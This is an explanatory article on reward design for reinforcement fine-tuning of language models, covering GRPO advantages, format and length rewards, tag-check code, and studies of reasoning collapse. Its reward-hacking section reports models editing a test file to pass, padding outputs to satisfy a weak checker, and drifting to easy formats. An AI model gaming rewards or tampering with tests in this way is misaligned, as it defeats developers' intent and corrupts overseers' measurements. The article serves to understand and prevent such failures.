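# Reward functions for length, reasoning quality and structure tags in reinforcement fine-tuning

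## How a reward function changes a model

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes answers to a set of questions, a program called the reward function gives each answer a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score is based on a check that a computer can run, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running code against tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR has produced much of the recent progress in models that reason at length before answering.

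Developers often add auxiliary rewards, which are parts of the reward that score something other than whether the final answer is correct. A format reward is an auxiliary reward for using a fixed structure, such as a point for putting the answer inside required tags. A length reward is one that depends on how much text the model produced, such as a deduction for running too long.

The points for length, reasoning quality and structure tags are added to the points for a correct answer, and the training algorithm receives only the total. Anyone who writes or evaluates a reward function therefore needs to know how the algorithm uses that total.

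### Tokens, traces and rollouts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one of them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of reward design, put this into the vocabulary of reinforcement learning: the prompt plus the text so far is the state, the next token is an action, and the model is the policy that picks actions. (Hence the habit, in technical papers, of writing "the policy" for the model.)

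A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its answer. The trace can be very long. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it allowed 32,768 tokens per output at first and 65,536 later. The trace is ordinary text, which the model produces in the same way as the answer. By a convention set in the prompt, the reasoning goes between one pair of tags and the answer between another.

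A rollout is one complete output, including both the trace and the answer. Because the model samples tokens randomly, the same prompt produces different rollouts, and the training method depends on those differences. A group is a set of rollouts for the same prompt.

### One training step

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It simplifies proximal policy optimization, an older method that trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO removes this network and instead uses the average score of several answers to the same question as the expected reward.

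Each step begins with the current model answering the same question many times, 64 in DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1-Zero. The number is a compromise between learning speed per step and learning speed in wall-clock time. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared group sizes before training a trillion-parameter model. The model learned fastest per step with groups of 32 and fastest in wall-clock time with groups of 8, so they chose 16.

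Next, the reward function scores every rollout, one number apiece. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each number, and divides what is left by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. The result is the advantage. For rollout i in a group of G, with rewards r₁ to r_G:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his online textbook, Lambert describes the advantage as a measure of how good a completion is relative to average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation puts groups with widely and narrowly spread scores on a common scale. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division biases training, so its variant, Dr. GRPO, omits it and only subtracts the group's mean.

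The last step is to update the model. Lambert describes the update as multiplying the direction that would make a given token more likely, in terms of the model's parameters, by a number for how good the outcome was. A positive number makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative number makes it less likely. Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a sound step in a wrong answer becomes less likely along with the error that spoiled it, and a pointless detour in a right answer becomes more likely. The method still works because, over thousands of rollouts, sound steps should appear more often in right answers.

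DeepSeek's version also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes it for drifting from a reference copy. Neither changes the advantages. Each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 512 rollouts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

Only reward differences within a group affect training. Adding ten points to every rollout's reward leaves the advantages unchanged. If all rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Manning's summary of a textbook chapter, *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, therefore treats a perfect average reward as a reason to stop training. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards groups with identical scores and keeps only those with at least one right and one wrong answer.

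### Four rollouts and two criteria

Suppose the reward function gives one point for a correct answer and one point for correct tags, and the model produces four rollouts for a maths question, one for each combination.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only correctness counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with tags | 2 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Right, without tags | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong, with tags | 1 | 0 | −1 |
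| Wrong, without tags | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |

The mean reward is 1, so the deviations from it are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their squares average 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing the deviations by it gives the third column. The 0.71 is the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts; dividing by one fewer would give ±1.22 in the third column. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a shortcut for the last column. With k right answers out of G and one point for each, the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G, which is 0.5 here.

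In the middle rows, a wrong answer in tags and a right answer without them both have an advantage of 0. Before the developer added the tag point, the right answer had an advantage of +1 and the wrong one had −1, so training would have made the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely. The tag point removes both effects from this group.

Ties like this can occur whenever rewards are added before they are normalised. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of rewards for image captioning, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish outputs with the same weighted sum, even if they score differently on the individual criteria. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising the rewards separately before adding them. This distinguishes more combinations of rewards, but it would not break the tie in this group, because half the rollouts are right and half have tags, so the two criteria still cancel. Giving fewer points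 for tags than for correctness does break the tie, although dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge a small term again when the rest of the reward is the same across the group.

The problem is easier to see with a harder question. Suppose all four answers are wrong, but two have tags, which earn one point. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training now makes the two tagged answers more likely, so a positive advantage doesn't mean that an answer is right. Since every token in an answer shares its advantage, the faulty reasoning becomes more likely along with the tags. This may do little harm if the model learns the tags quickly, because once every rollout has them, the tag point no longer affects the advantages.

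### Where the pairing comes from

Much of the later work follows DeepSeek-R1, which appeared in January 2025. For R1-Zero, the first of the two models in the paper, DeepSeek trained a base model without supervised examples of reasoning, using rewards that fixed rules could compute. The accuracy reward for mathematics was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The prompt specified a format for that answer, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find it. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the solutions. Rollouts earned a format reward for keeping their reasoning between think tags. The total reward was the sum of the accuracy and format rewards, weighted equally.

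(The paper's own introduction describes the signal as resting solely on correct final answers, and the format term only turns up in the section on reward design. It must have seemed a minor matter.)

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The whole training recipe produced this gain, so the format reward's contribution can't be isolated from it, but the result shows that such a simple reward need not prevent a very large improvement in reasoning.

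The pairing is still in use. A year and a half later, Tang and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, trained their trillion-parameter model on the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, each either 0 or 1, but they computed the two differently. They scored accuracy with rule-based matching on the early, easy problems and with an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) on harder ones, where a correct answer can take several valid forms. Their format score required both think and answer tags and a proper stop after the last tag. They adopted this rule after a looser one let the model end its output with garbled text.

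Some developers leave out the format point. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correctness, because format rewards can hinder exploration, in which the model tries different ways to reach an answer. In the four-rollout example, training reinforces an unusual but correct solution without tags no more than a conventional but incorrect one with tags, which illustrates one way this can happen.

### What correctness alone leaves out

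The most practical reason for an auxiliary reward is that the program has to find the answer before it can check it. If the program only looks inside a box or a pair of tags, it will miss a right answer written in the middle of a sentence and score it as wrong. The example above assumed that the program could also read untagged answers. If it can't, the rewards become 2, 0, 1 and 0, and the advantages become about +1.51, −0.90, +0.30 and −0.90. The untagged right answer now gets the same advantage as the untagged wrong one, and the tagged wrong answer gets a higher advantage than both. This is defensible, since an answer that nobody can extract is of little use to the software downstream, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

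Longer responses also take more computing time, both in training and each time somebody uses the model, and a reward that counts only correctness does not penalize this. The final Ring-Zero model has settings for how long it reasons. On the lowest setting, it averaged 2,353 tokens and scored 68.8% on the 2026 edition of AIME. On the highest, it scored 91.4% but averaged 20,817 tokens, nearly nine times as many.

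R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, a problem for anyone who has to check the reasoning or build on it. For R1, the successor, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. In DeepSeek's tests, the reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

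The last reason is that the signal is sparse. A correctness reward arrives once, after what may be thousands of tokens, and Pan and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to work out which tokens contributed to it. *DeepSeekMath* had suggested that a reward given only at the end might be neither sufficient nor efficient for complex problems. On hard questions, the reward may never arrive. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will fail all 16 attempts in a group about 85% of the time, and those groups carry no information about how to solve it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, advises readers whose reward is stuck at zero to check the spread of scores within groups, the code that extracts answers and the format reward, and then to consider partial credit.

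A format reward can get a stalled training run moving, but mainly by making correct answers possible to find. When every answer in a group is wrong, the reward distinguishes them only by their tagging, which gives the model no information about the mathematics.

### Reward hacking

A reward function is a program that approximates what the developer wants with a score. Reward hacking means raising that score in a way that defeats its purpose. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) defines it similarly, as training on a proxy reward that leads to behaviour that diverges from the intended objective.

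*Right in the Right Way* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes a program to solve an arithmetic puzzle. The reward function runs the program against a test file that the model can edit, so the model can pass by solving the puzzle or by changing the test. The researchers measured hacking as the gap between this score and the score the same programs got on an untouched copy of the test. Training only on the score from the editable test quickly produced a model that exploited the loophole. The researchers chose a task with one that was easy to reach, so this speed is weak evidence about other tasks, but the model learned to exploit the loophole in the ordinary way. When some rollouts happen to tamper with the test and score above their group's mean, the update makes tampering more likely, even if no rollout contains a plan to cheat.

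Outside such experiments there is usually no untouched copy to compare against, and problems become apparent late. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. More training does not fix this by itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reviews earlier experiments which found that stronger optimisation and more capable models can widen the gap between the proxy and the intended reward. DeepSeek chose fixed rules for R1-Zero out of the same concern, because its researchers had seen reward hacking when they used learned reward models in large-scale training. In R1, they used preference-based rewards for general helpfulness only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

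How easily a model can game an auxiliary reward depends a good deal on why developers include the criterion. They want some criteria met for their own sake, such as a parseable answer. If the program can read the answer, it doesn't matter how the model came to write it that way. The language-consistency reward is mostly of this sort too, which is why DeepSeek could reasonably accept slightly lower performance in exchange for consistent language.

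Other criteria stand in for something that the program cannot measure. Length is the standard example. A developer who rewards long traces hopes that more tokens mean more effort and that more effort means better reasoning, but a model can produce the tokens without the effort. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a controlled example of this, using tasks that had an exact reward and several checkers that were deliberately weakened. One checker rewarded sufficiency, roughly whether the output contained enough, and the trained model satisfied it by padding, including the inflated citations that the researchers had predicted. Compared with training on the exact reward, training on this checker lowered the true reward in every replication run, and the drop was statistically significant in most of them.

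A developer can test a criterion by imagining the easiest way to meet it and asking whether that result would be acceptable. The same measurement can pass or fail this test depending on its purpose. A penalty on tokens passes if the aim is to save money, because fewer tokens cost less, though the answers may get worse. A bonus for tokens fails if the aim is careful thought, because the model can earn it with padding. Answer tags pass because their purpose is to let a program find the answer, which they do whenever they are present. Think tags fail if the developer wants them to make the model think, because a pair with one empty sentence between them still meets the criterion.

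## Checking for think and answer tags

A tag check takes the text of one rollout and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The code is short, but its details affect which outputs training reinforces. Some developers give a point only when the whole structure is right, and others give part of a point for each tag.

### Whole patterns and single tags

Hugging Face maintains TRL, an open-source library for training language models with GRPO and similar methods. TRL has a ready-made check called think_format_reward, which returns either 1.0 or 0.0. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, the documentation page for it, describes a check on whether the reasoning sits between an opening and a closing think tag. A reference page at Mintlify, a documentation host, prints the regular expression behind it (a regular expression is a pattern that software matches against text). With THINK_OPEN and THINK_CLOSE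 standing for the two tags, the pattern is:

`^THINK_OPEN(?!.*THINK_OPEN)(.*?)THINK_CLOSE.*$`

The output has to begin with the opening tag, no second opening tag may follow, and a closing tag has to come somewhere later. After that, anything goes. Plain string operations do the same job:

```python
def think_check(text):
    return float(text.startswith(THINK_OPEN)
                 and text.count(THINK_OPEN) == 1
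                 and THINK_CLOSE in text)
```

Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, also has a tag count that gives partial credit. Other projects have copied the idea. MaxEnt-GRPO's *maxent_grpo.rewards*, the documentation of another training library, describes its own version as "Open-R1-compatible partial credit". Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, print code of this kind, which comes down to a quarter point for each of four tags that appears exactly once:

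```python
def tag_count(text):
    tags = [THINK_OPEN, THINK_CLOSE, ANSWER_OPEN, ANSWER_CLOSE]
    return sum(0.25 for tag in tags if text.count(tag) == 1)
```

A stricter pattern covers both blocks and allows nothing after them. Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview*, documentation from a company that hosts models, gives this one as an example:

`^THINK_OPEN\n.*?THINK_CLOSE\nANSWER_OPEN\n.*?ANSWER_CLOSE$`

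The table shows what each check returns for five answers to "What is 2 + 2?", with every tag on its own line.

| Output | TRL pattern | Tag count | Fireworks pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: one think block, then one answer block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclosed: no closing think tag | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Repeated: two think blocks, then an answer block | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Empty think block, then an answer block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
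| Correct, with more text after the answer block | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The strictest-looking pattern accepts the repeated think blocks because its wildcard matches any text, including tags, and so covers everything between the first opening tag and the last closing one. TRL's pattern prevents this with the bracketed condition after the first tag, which rules out a second opening tag.

All three checks accept an empty think block. This is deliberate in TRL, whose unit tests for the function include an empty block among the valid outputs. A model can therefore stop reasoning and still earn the full format reward, and some do.

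A few more cases tend to surprise people:

- TRL's pattern rejects an output with a space or a line break before the first tag. It accepts one with two closing tags, because it only counts the opening ones.
- The tag count ignores order, so an output with its answer block before its think block gets full marks. Lu and colleagues left order unchecked because their models picked it up anyway.
- Some of their templates count each tag together with the line breaks around it. A well-formed output on a single line then scores 0.
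- In Python, the MULTILINE flag makes the dollar sign match at the end of any line. Adding it to the Fireworks pattern would let the last output in the table through if the extra text started on a new line.

Partial credit helps most at the start of training, when it lets the model learn the format one tag at a time. Suppose all four rollouts in a group have wrong answers and contain zero, one, two and three of the four tags. A check that requires all four tags gives every rollout 0, so the group has no effect on the model. Counting tags gives rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which become advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

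The drawback is that an output with an unclosed think block loses only a quarter point, even though downstream software may be unable to tell the reasoning from the answer. One solution is to build the requirement into the correctness check. According to Hugging Face's documentation, TRL's reasoning_accuracy_reward function looks for the answer only after the last closing think tag. A correct answer inside an unfinished trace scores 0, so the reward encourages the model to close the block even without a format reward.

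### Two attempts to stop garbled endings

If a format check is too loose, the model can produce output that the developer didn't think to forbid. Tang and colleagues rejected Format A, the looser of their rules, which required only a think block. Under this rule, the outputs of a 104-billion-parameter model, the smaller of the two they trained, rapidly grew longer with garbled text after the answer, while the reward did not change.

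Format A didn't check anything after the think block, so a garbled ending didn't lower the reward. That explains why training didn't remove it, but not why the outputs kept getting longer. The loss function probably contributed to the growth. In the early stage of training, Tang and colleagues summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by output length, because their base model wrote short answers and they wanted it to reason for longer. This gives a long, high-scoring rollout more influence than a short one, whatever its extra tokens contain. They blame the same choice for needless growth elsewhere in their training.

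Format B, the rule they kept, added a closed answer block followed by the end-of-text token, which a model uses to end its output. The runaway growth stopped. Because Format B added both requirements at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The end-of-text token seems the more likely cause, since the garbled text came after the answer.

In code, a rule like Format B might look like this:

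```python
def closed_and_stopped(text, stopped):
    tags = [THINK_OPEN, THINK_CLOSE, ANSWER_OPEN, ANSWER_CLOSE]
    if not stopped or any(text.count(t) != 1 for t in tags):
        return 0.0
    places = [text.index(t) for t in tags]
    return float(places == sorted(places)
                 and text.startswith(THINK_OPEN)
                 and text.rstrip().endswith(ANSWER_CLOSE))
```

The caller has to supply `stopped` because software often drops the end-of-text token when it turns tokens back into text. A rollout that hit the length limit has no end-of-text token. On the five outputs in the table, this function returns 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0.

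Anyone copying Format B also has to decide whether a correct answer that fails it keeps its accuracy point. It would under the simple sum that Tang and colleagues use, but they also write that only properly terminated rollouts receive any credit, which would remove the point. The second reading is a form of gating (giving one reward only if another condition holds) and puts much more pressure on the model to stop.

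Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the model from producing gibberish after its answer. Their rule gave a reward of 0 if more than about 70 characters followed the last boxed answer. They report that the rule could cause an early collapse of training, a lasting drop in the model's performance, and substantially lower accuracy.

They say only that the rule was too restrictive, but the code suggests some possible reasons for the collapse. Seventy characters is about a dozen words, so a rollout can lose its point for one ordinary closing sentence. The rule also has a loophole. Because it looks for the last box, a model can write any amount of text after its first boxed answer and still earn the point by boxing the answer again at the end. Format B avoids both problems because it allows any text inside the answer block and only requires the model to stop afterwards.

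This is thin evidence for a general rule about strictness, because Lu and colleagues give no scores for the 70-character run and don't name the model. From their experience, they conclude more broadly that simple additive rewards often work best and that regular expressions and conditional logic can reduce accuracy. Tang and colleagues' result with a strict rule shows that this doesn't always hold.

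Strict tags also did comparatively well as a reward in a small experiment described in the LessWrong post *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*. It compared three ways of finding the answer in an output: taking the last number, reading the tags leniently, and reading them strictly. Taking the last number was the most faithful, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false and missed matches) of 0.938, against 0.813 for lenient tags and 0.473 for strict ones. The order reversed when the methods were used as rewards. The model trained on the last number reached an accuracy of 0.320 according to a judge, against 0.460 for lenient tags and 0.480 for strict ones. A method that reads a model's current outputs accurately can still be a poor reward, perhaps because it is easier to satisfy without solving the problem.

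### When the template supplies the opening tag

Sometimes the check is fine but receives the wrong text. Before a conversation reaches a chat model, software puts it in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. DeepSeek had trained smaller "distilled" models to imitate R1. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, the Open-R1 developer lewtun wondered why these models didn't seem to learn the project's format reward when Qwen and Llama models did so almost immediately.

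Their chat template already contains the opening think tag at the point where the model starts writing, so the model's own text begins with the reasoning and has only a closing tag. Open-R1 checked only the model's own text, where the opening tag could hardly ever appear. TRL's function has the same problem, and Hugging Face's unit tests require a score of 0 for an output that has reasoning followed by a lone closing tag.

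The template also deleted everything up to the closing think tag when the software passed a finished answer back through it, so the reasoning was gone before the check ran.

Training doesn't crash when this happens, but every rollout gets a format score of 0, so the format reward drops out of the advantages. The only symptom is a flat line on a chart, which looks just like a model failing to learn the format. With a reward that counts tags, the line would level off at 0.75 instead, because the model can still produce three of the four tags.

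The thread contains several fixes. The quickest is to put the missing tag back before checking:

```python
text = THINK_OPEN + "\n" + completion
```

A developer can also replace the chat template, which Open-R1 eventually let its users do. Lu and colleagues instead changed the scoring for templates that supply the opening think tag, counting only the three remaining tags at a third of a point each.

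Removing the tag from the template isn't always a good idea. According to lewtun, DeepSeek put it there because a distilled model that has to write the tag itself typically reverts to the format of the model it came from. He also said that answer tags aren't natural for these models and that the models probably don't need a format reward.

A format reward can stay at zero for other reasons. Another Open-R1 member reported in the thread that SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct learned both accuracy and format when training began with a warmup, during which the size of the updates gradually increases. Without the warmup, accuracy improved faster but the format reward stayed at zero. The easiest way to tell these cases apart is to print one raw output, exactly as the check receives it, and see whether any output could pass.

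### What a format reward teaches

Once the check works, the model usually learns the format quickly, but it is harder to say what else it learns. Lu and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of prompt templates, each with its own format reward. Some templates asked for think and answer tags, some for free-form reasoning, and some for a separate block in which the model checked its work. The format rewards seem to have helped by keeping the outputs varied.

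When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with the varied prompts but without the format rewards, it largely did not follow the instructions and wrote free-form answers. Training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. With the format rewards, accuracy kept improving past 2,000 steps. This comparison involved rewards for many formats, so it is weak evidence about a run with only one.

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model could improve without correct answers to learn from. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight rollouts per problem, and compared three rewards. The baseline gave 1 point for a correct answer, the second gave 1 point for an answer in a valid format, and the third added a term for length.

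Their format reward checked for well-formed mathematics instead of tags. An answer passed if SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted it. This is closer to the real task than checking for tags, but an answer of 5 passes even when the right answer is 7.

For the length term, let x be the length of the output divided by the maximum length, and let p be the point at which the reward peaks, by default 0.5:

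R = 1 − (1 − x/p)² if x ≤ p

R = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x > p

An output a quarter of the maximum length earns 0.75, one at half earns 1, one at three quarters earns 0.5, and one that reaches the maximum loses a point. An output with an invalid format can lose points for its length but can't gain any.

For about the first 15 steps, the model trained on format alone performed about as well as the one trained on correct answers. Xin and colleagues estimate that roughly 85% of the total improvement came in this period. After that, the format-only model barely improved, even after 100 steps. The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks for this model and five others.

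| Model | Before training | Right answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

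Rewarding format alone produced 91% of the gain from rewarding right answers on the 7B Qwen model, 77% on the 72B model, just under 60% on OctoThinker and 44% on Mathstral. The main result, that rewarding format and length beat rewarding right answers on the 7B model, is less certain than it looks. More than half of the lead comes from AIME 2024, one of the three benchmarks, where the format-and-length model solved just two more of the 30 problems than the baseline did.

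Part of the gain from the format reward comes from more answers becoming readable. In a separate test on the MATH500 benchmark, format-only training raised the share of validly formatted answers from 87.3% to 96.3%, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.1%. If the newly readable answers were right as often as those already readable, they would explain about 6 of the 8 points gained. Fine-tuning the model on its own well-formatted outputs, without reinforcement learning, did about as well, at 71.3%.

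The length term helped on most of the models, but its shape mattered. When Xin and colleagues tried an earlier design that combined a point for correctness with a reward that increased with output length, more than half of the outputs reached the length limit by step 54. Even with their own curve, some outputs repeated phrases, possibly because repetition increased the length reward.

### New ability or better use of old ability

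Xin and colleagues conclude that the training brought out knowledge the model already had. Their main evidence is pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts is right. Before training, the 7B model's pass@64 was 94.0% on MATH500 and 92.8% on AMC 2023. Training with any of the three rewards changed these figures by no more than about two and a half points. The right answers were already among the model's attempts, and training made them come up more often on the first try. AIME 2024 supports this conclusion less well, since training on right answers raised pass@64 there from 63.3% to 73.3%, a gain of three problems. The format-only and format-and-length models each gained one problem.

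Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) took the same idea much further in *Spurious Rewards*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards with little or no connection to correctness, including random ones. Random rewards raised its MATH500 score by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for rewards based on correct answers. The spurious rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

A random reward carries no information about which answer is better. Shao and colleagues attributed this result to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the model. They argued that clipping favours tokens that already have a high probability, so training strengthens the model's existing behaviour whatever the scores are. If that behaviour is useful for mathematics, as it seems to be in Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy goes up.

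This raises the possibility, for every result in this area, that a format reward on a Qwen model works no better than a random reward. Xin and colleagues tested part of this by turning clipping off. Their format-and-length model still averaged 55.0, compared with 56.8 with clipping and 36.6 before training. Its gains therefore don't depend on clipping, although a random-reward run in the same set-up would have been a useful comparison.

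A second objection, made by Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that Qwen2.5 may have seen the benchmarks during its original training, in which case a crude reward might only help it recall the answers. Xin and colleagues responded by testing on three benchmarks that Wu and colleagues had found to be clean. The 7B model's average score rose from 5.2 to 14.6 when the reward covered format alone, to 16.3 when it covered correct answers, and to 18.8 when it covered format and length. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

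Tang and colleagues found some evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out abilities a model already has. They tracked pass@1024, the same measure with 1,024 attempts, which rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. But their reward included correctness throughout, so the discovery phase can't be attributed to the format reward.

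On this evidence, a format reward is most useful when a model can already solve many of the problems but often fails to format its answers correctly. Xin and colleagues expect limited gains from a weak base model. In the LessWrong experiment, training on format alone raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

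## When the model stops reasoning despite a reward for it

Training can stop a model from reasoning before it answers, even with a format reward for think tags that is meant to encourage this. Most tag checks accept an empty think block, so the model keeps reasoning only if doing so leads to enough additional correct answers, and on some tasks it doesn't.

### Why a direct answer can win

Suppose a rollout earns one point for a correct answer and one for a valid format, and the model gets a certain type of question right 60% of the time whether or not it reasons first. A direct answer then earns 1.6 points on average. A reasoned answer would earn the same, except that in a longer output the model is more likely to leave a tag unclosed or hit the token limit before it reaches the answer. If one reasoned rollout in ten fails this way and earns no points, their average falls to 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44.

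Another group might have two direct answers and two reasoned ones. All four would reach the right answer, but the token limit cuts off one of the reasoned rollouts. The rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 0, which give advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. The direct answers average +0.58 and the reasoned ones −0.58. Over many such groups, the model shifts towards answering directly, although it gets no reward for brevity.

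Reasoning can persist despite the risk of truncation if it raises accuracy enough to compensate. In the example, accuracy would have to rise from 60% to about 78%, because 0.9 × 1.78 is about 1.6. Without the format point, 67% would be enough. A format point that direct answers can also earn therefore makes it harder for reasoning to persist, because a truncated rollout loses that point too.

### A reward that accepted both formats

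In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained six models from five families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and logic problems. They used three training algorithms: a version of GRPO, its relative DAPO, and REINFORCE++. Their strict format reward required a think block followed by an answer block. Their "composite" reward also accepted several alternating think and answer blocks, or an answer block alone, so models could choose whether to include a think block.

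Every run with the composite reward converged on writing only the answer block, although the researchers had expected the models to think longer on hard problems and skip the thinking on easy ones. This usually reduced accuracy somewhat. The models trained with the strict reward were more accurate in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Their average lead across all 24 was 3.6 points, and their largest was 8.2 points.

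The sizes of the rewards help explain why the models stopped reasoning despite this loss. A correct answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 5, a difference of 8. A valid format earned 3 points and an invalid one lost 4, a difference of 7. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 92.4% with the strict reward and 85.5% with the composite one. That gap of 6.9 percentage points is worth about 0.55 points of reward per answer. The advantage would disappear if the full format failed about 8 percentage points more often than the answer block alone, which is plausible while a model is still learning the tags.

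The composite reward explicitly gave credit for answer-only output, so the experiment shows what happens when a format reward doesn't require reasoning, and is weaker evidence about rewards that do. The pattern also allowed any text inside the answer block. A score of 85.5% on GSM8K is high for a model of that size with no written working, so some of the reasoning probably moved inside the answer tags. Outputs did get much shorter, but the evidence that the models dropped their think tags is stronger than the evidence that they stopped reasoning.

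The experiments probably also covered fewer combinations than the setup suggests. Sanyal and colleagues put a typical run at about 7.5 GPU-hours and the whole project at about 200, which is enough for about 27 runs. Testing every combination of six models, four tasks, two rewards and three algorithms would take 144 runs.

### Easy formats first

Sanyal and colleagues then split the format into three nested requirements, each with its own reward: a boxed answer, a boxed answer inside answer tags, and the full structure with a think block. An output with the full structure earned all three rewards.

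With equal rewards, the models learned the requirements from easiest to hardest. The score for the box levelled off within 200 to 300 steps, the answer tags followed, and the full structure came last. (The paper's introduction says that the models never learned the full structure, but the results section describes its score climbing.)

Next, the researchers made the full structure worth four times as much as the box and twice as much as the answer tags. The models still learned the box first and made little progress on the rest for 150 to 200 steps. After that, the scores for the answer tags and the full structure rose together. According to the paper's abstract, the collapse persists even when the full structure has up to four times the weight. The effect in this experiment was milder, since the models did learn the full structure after a delay.

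In a third version, an output could meet only one of the three requirements, and each earned the same reward. In every run, the model settled on the boxed answer. Any output ending in a boxed answer met that requirement, even if a page of untagged working came first, so the models had again stopped using the tags but had not necessarily stopped reasoning.

The paper explains this with a "principle of least resistance", under which training follows whichever part of the reward is easiest to learn. As evidence, it compares two runs with different strengths of the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. With a weak penalty (0.1), the model moved far from its starting point, found the short format and earned a high reward. With a stronger one (0.3), it stayed closer to its starting point, didn't find the short format and earned a lower reward. Sanyal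 and colleagues conclude that the shortcut requires a large change in the model, not just a slow drift. They plot reward and length for these runs but not accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that a stronger penalty produces a better model.

Sampling explains much of the order, because training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. The GRPO and DAPO runs used groups of five outputs. If a model already boxes its answer half the time, about 94% of its groups will contain both boxed and unboxed answers, and the box reward will distinguish them. If it writes the full structure 1% of the time, only about 5% of its groups will contain an example, and quadrupling the reward for the structure has no effect on the other 95%. A developer who wants the full structure can therefore do more by getting the model to produce it at the start, with examples or a clearer prompt, than by raising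 the reward's weight.

### Collapse on questions of judgment, and three repairs

The same thing can happen when the reward covers only the final answer. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) covers four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix, such as deciding whether a user's query breaks sensitivity guidelines or whether a catalogue title answers a request. Human annotators supplied the reference labels. The prompts told the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another, but the reward depended only on the label.

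After about 70 steps of GRPO, the outputs shortened sharply. Dong and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and say the trace length heads towards zero, though in their figures it roughly halves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from about 300 tokens to 170 on query sensitivity and from about 280 to 150 on catalogue titles. They attribute this to the model improving faster when it guessed the label directly, so that training favoured guessing.

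On catalogue titles, this fits the mechanism above, because reasoning hadn't helped the model before training. Its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two labels) was 0.539 with reasoning and 0.544 without. Query sensitivity is more puzzling, because reasoning had raised the score from 0.748 to 0.805, and training brought it back down to 0.749.

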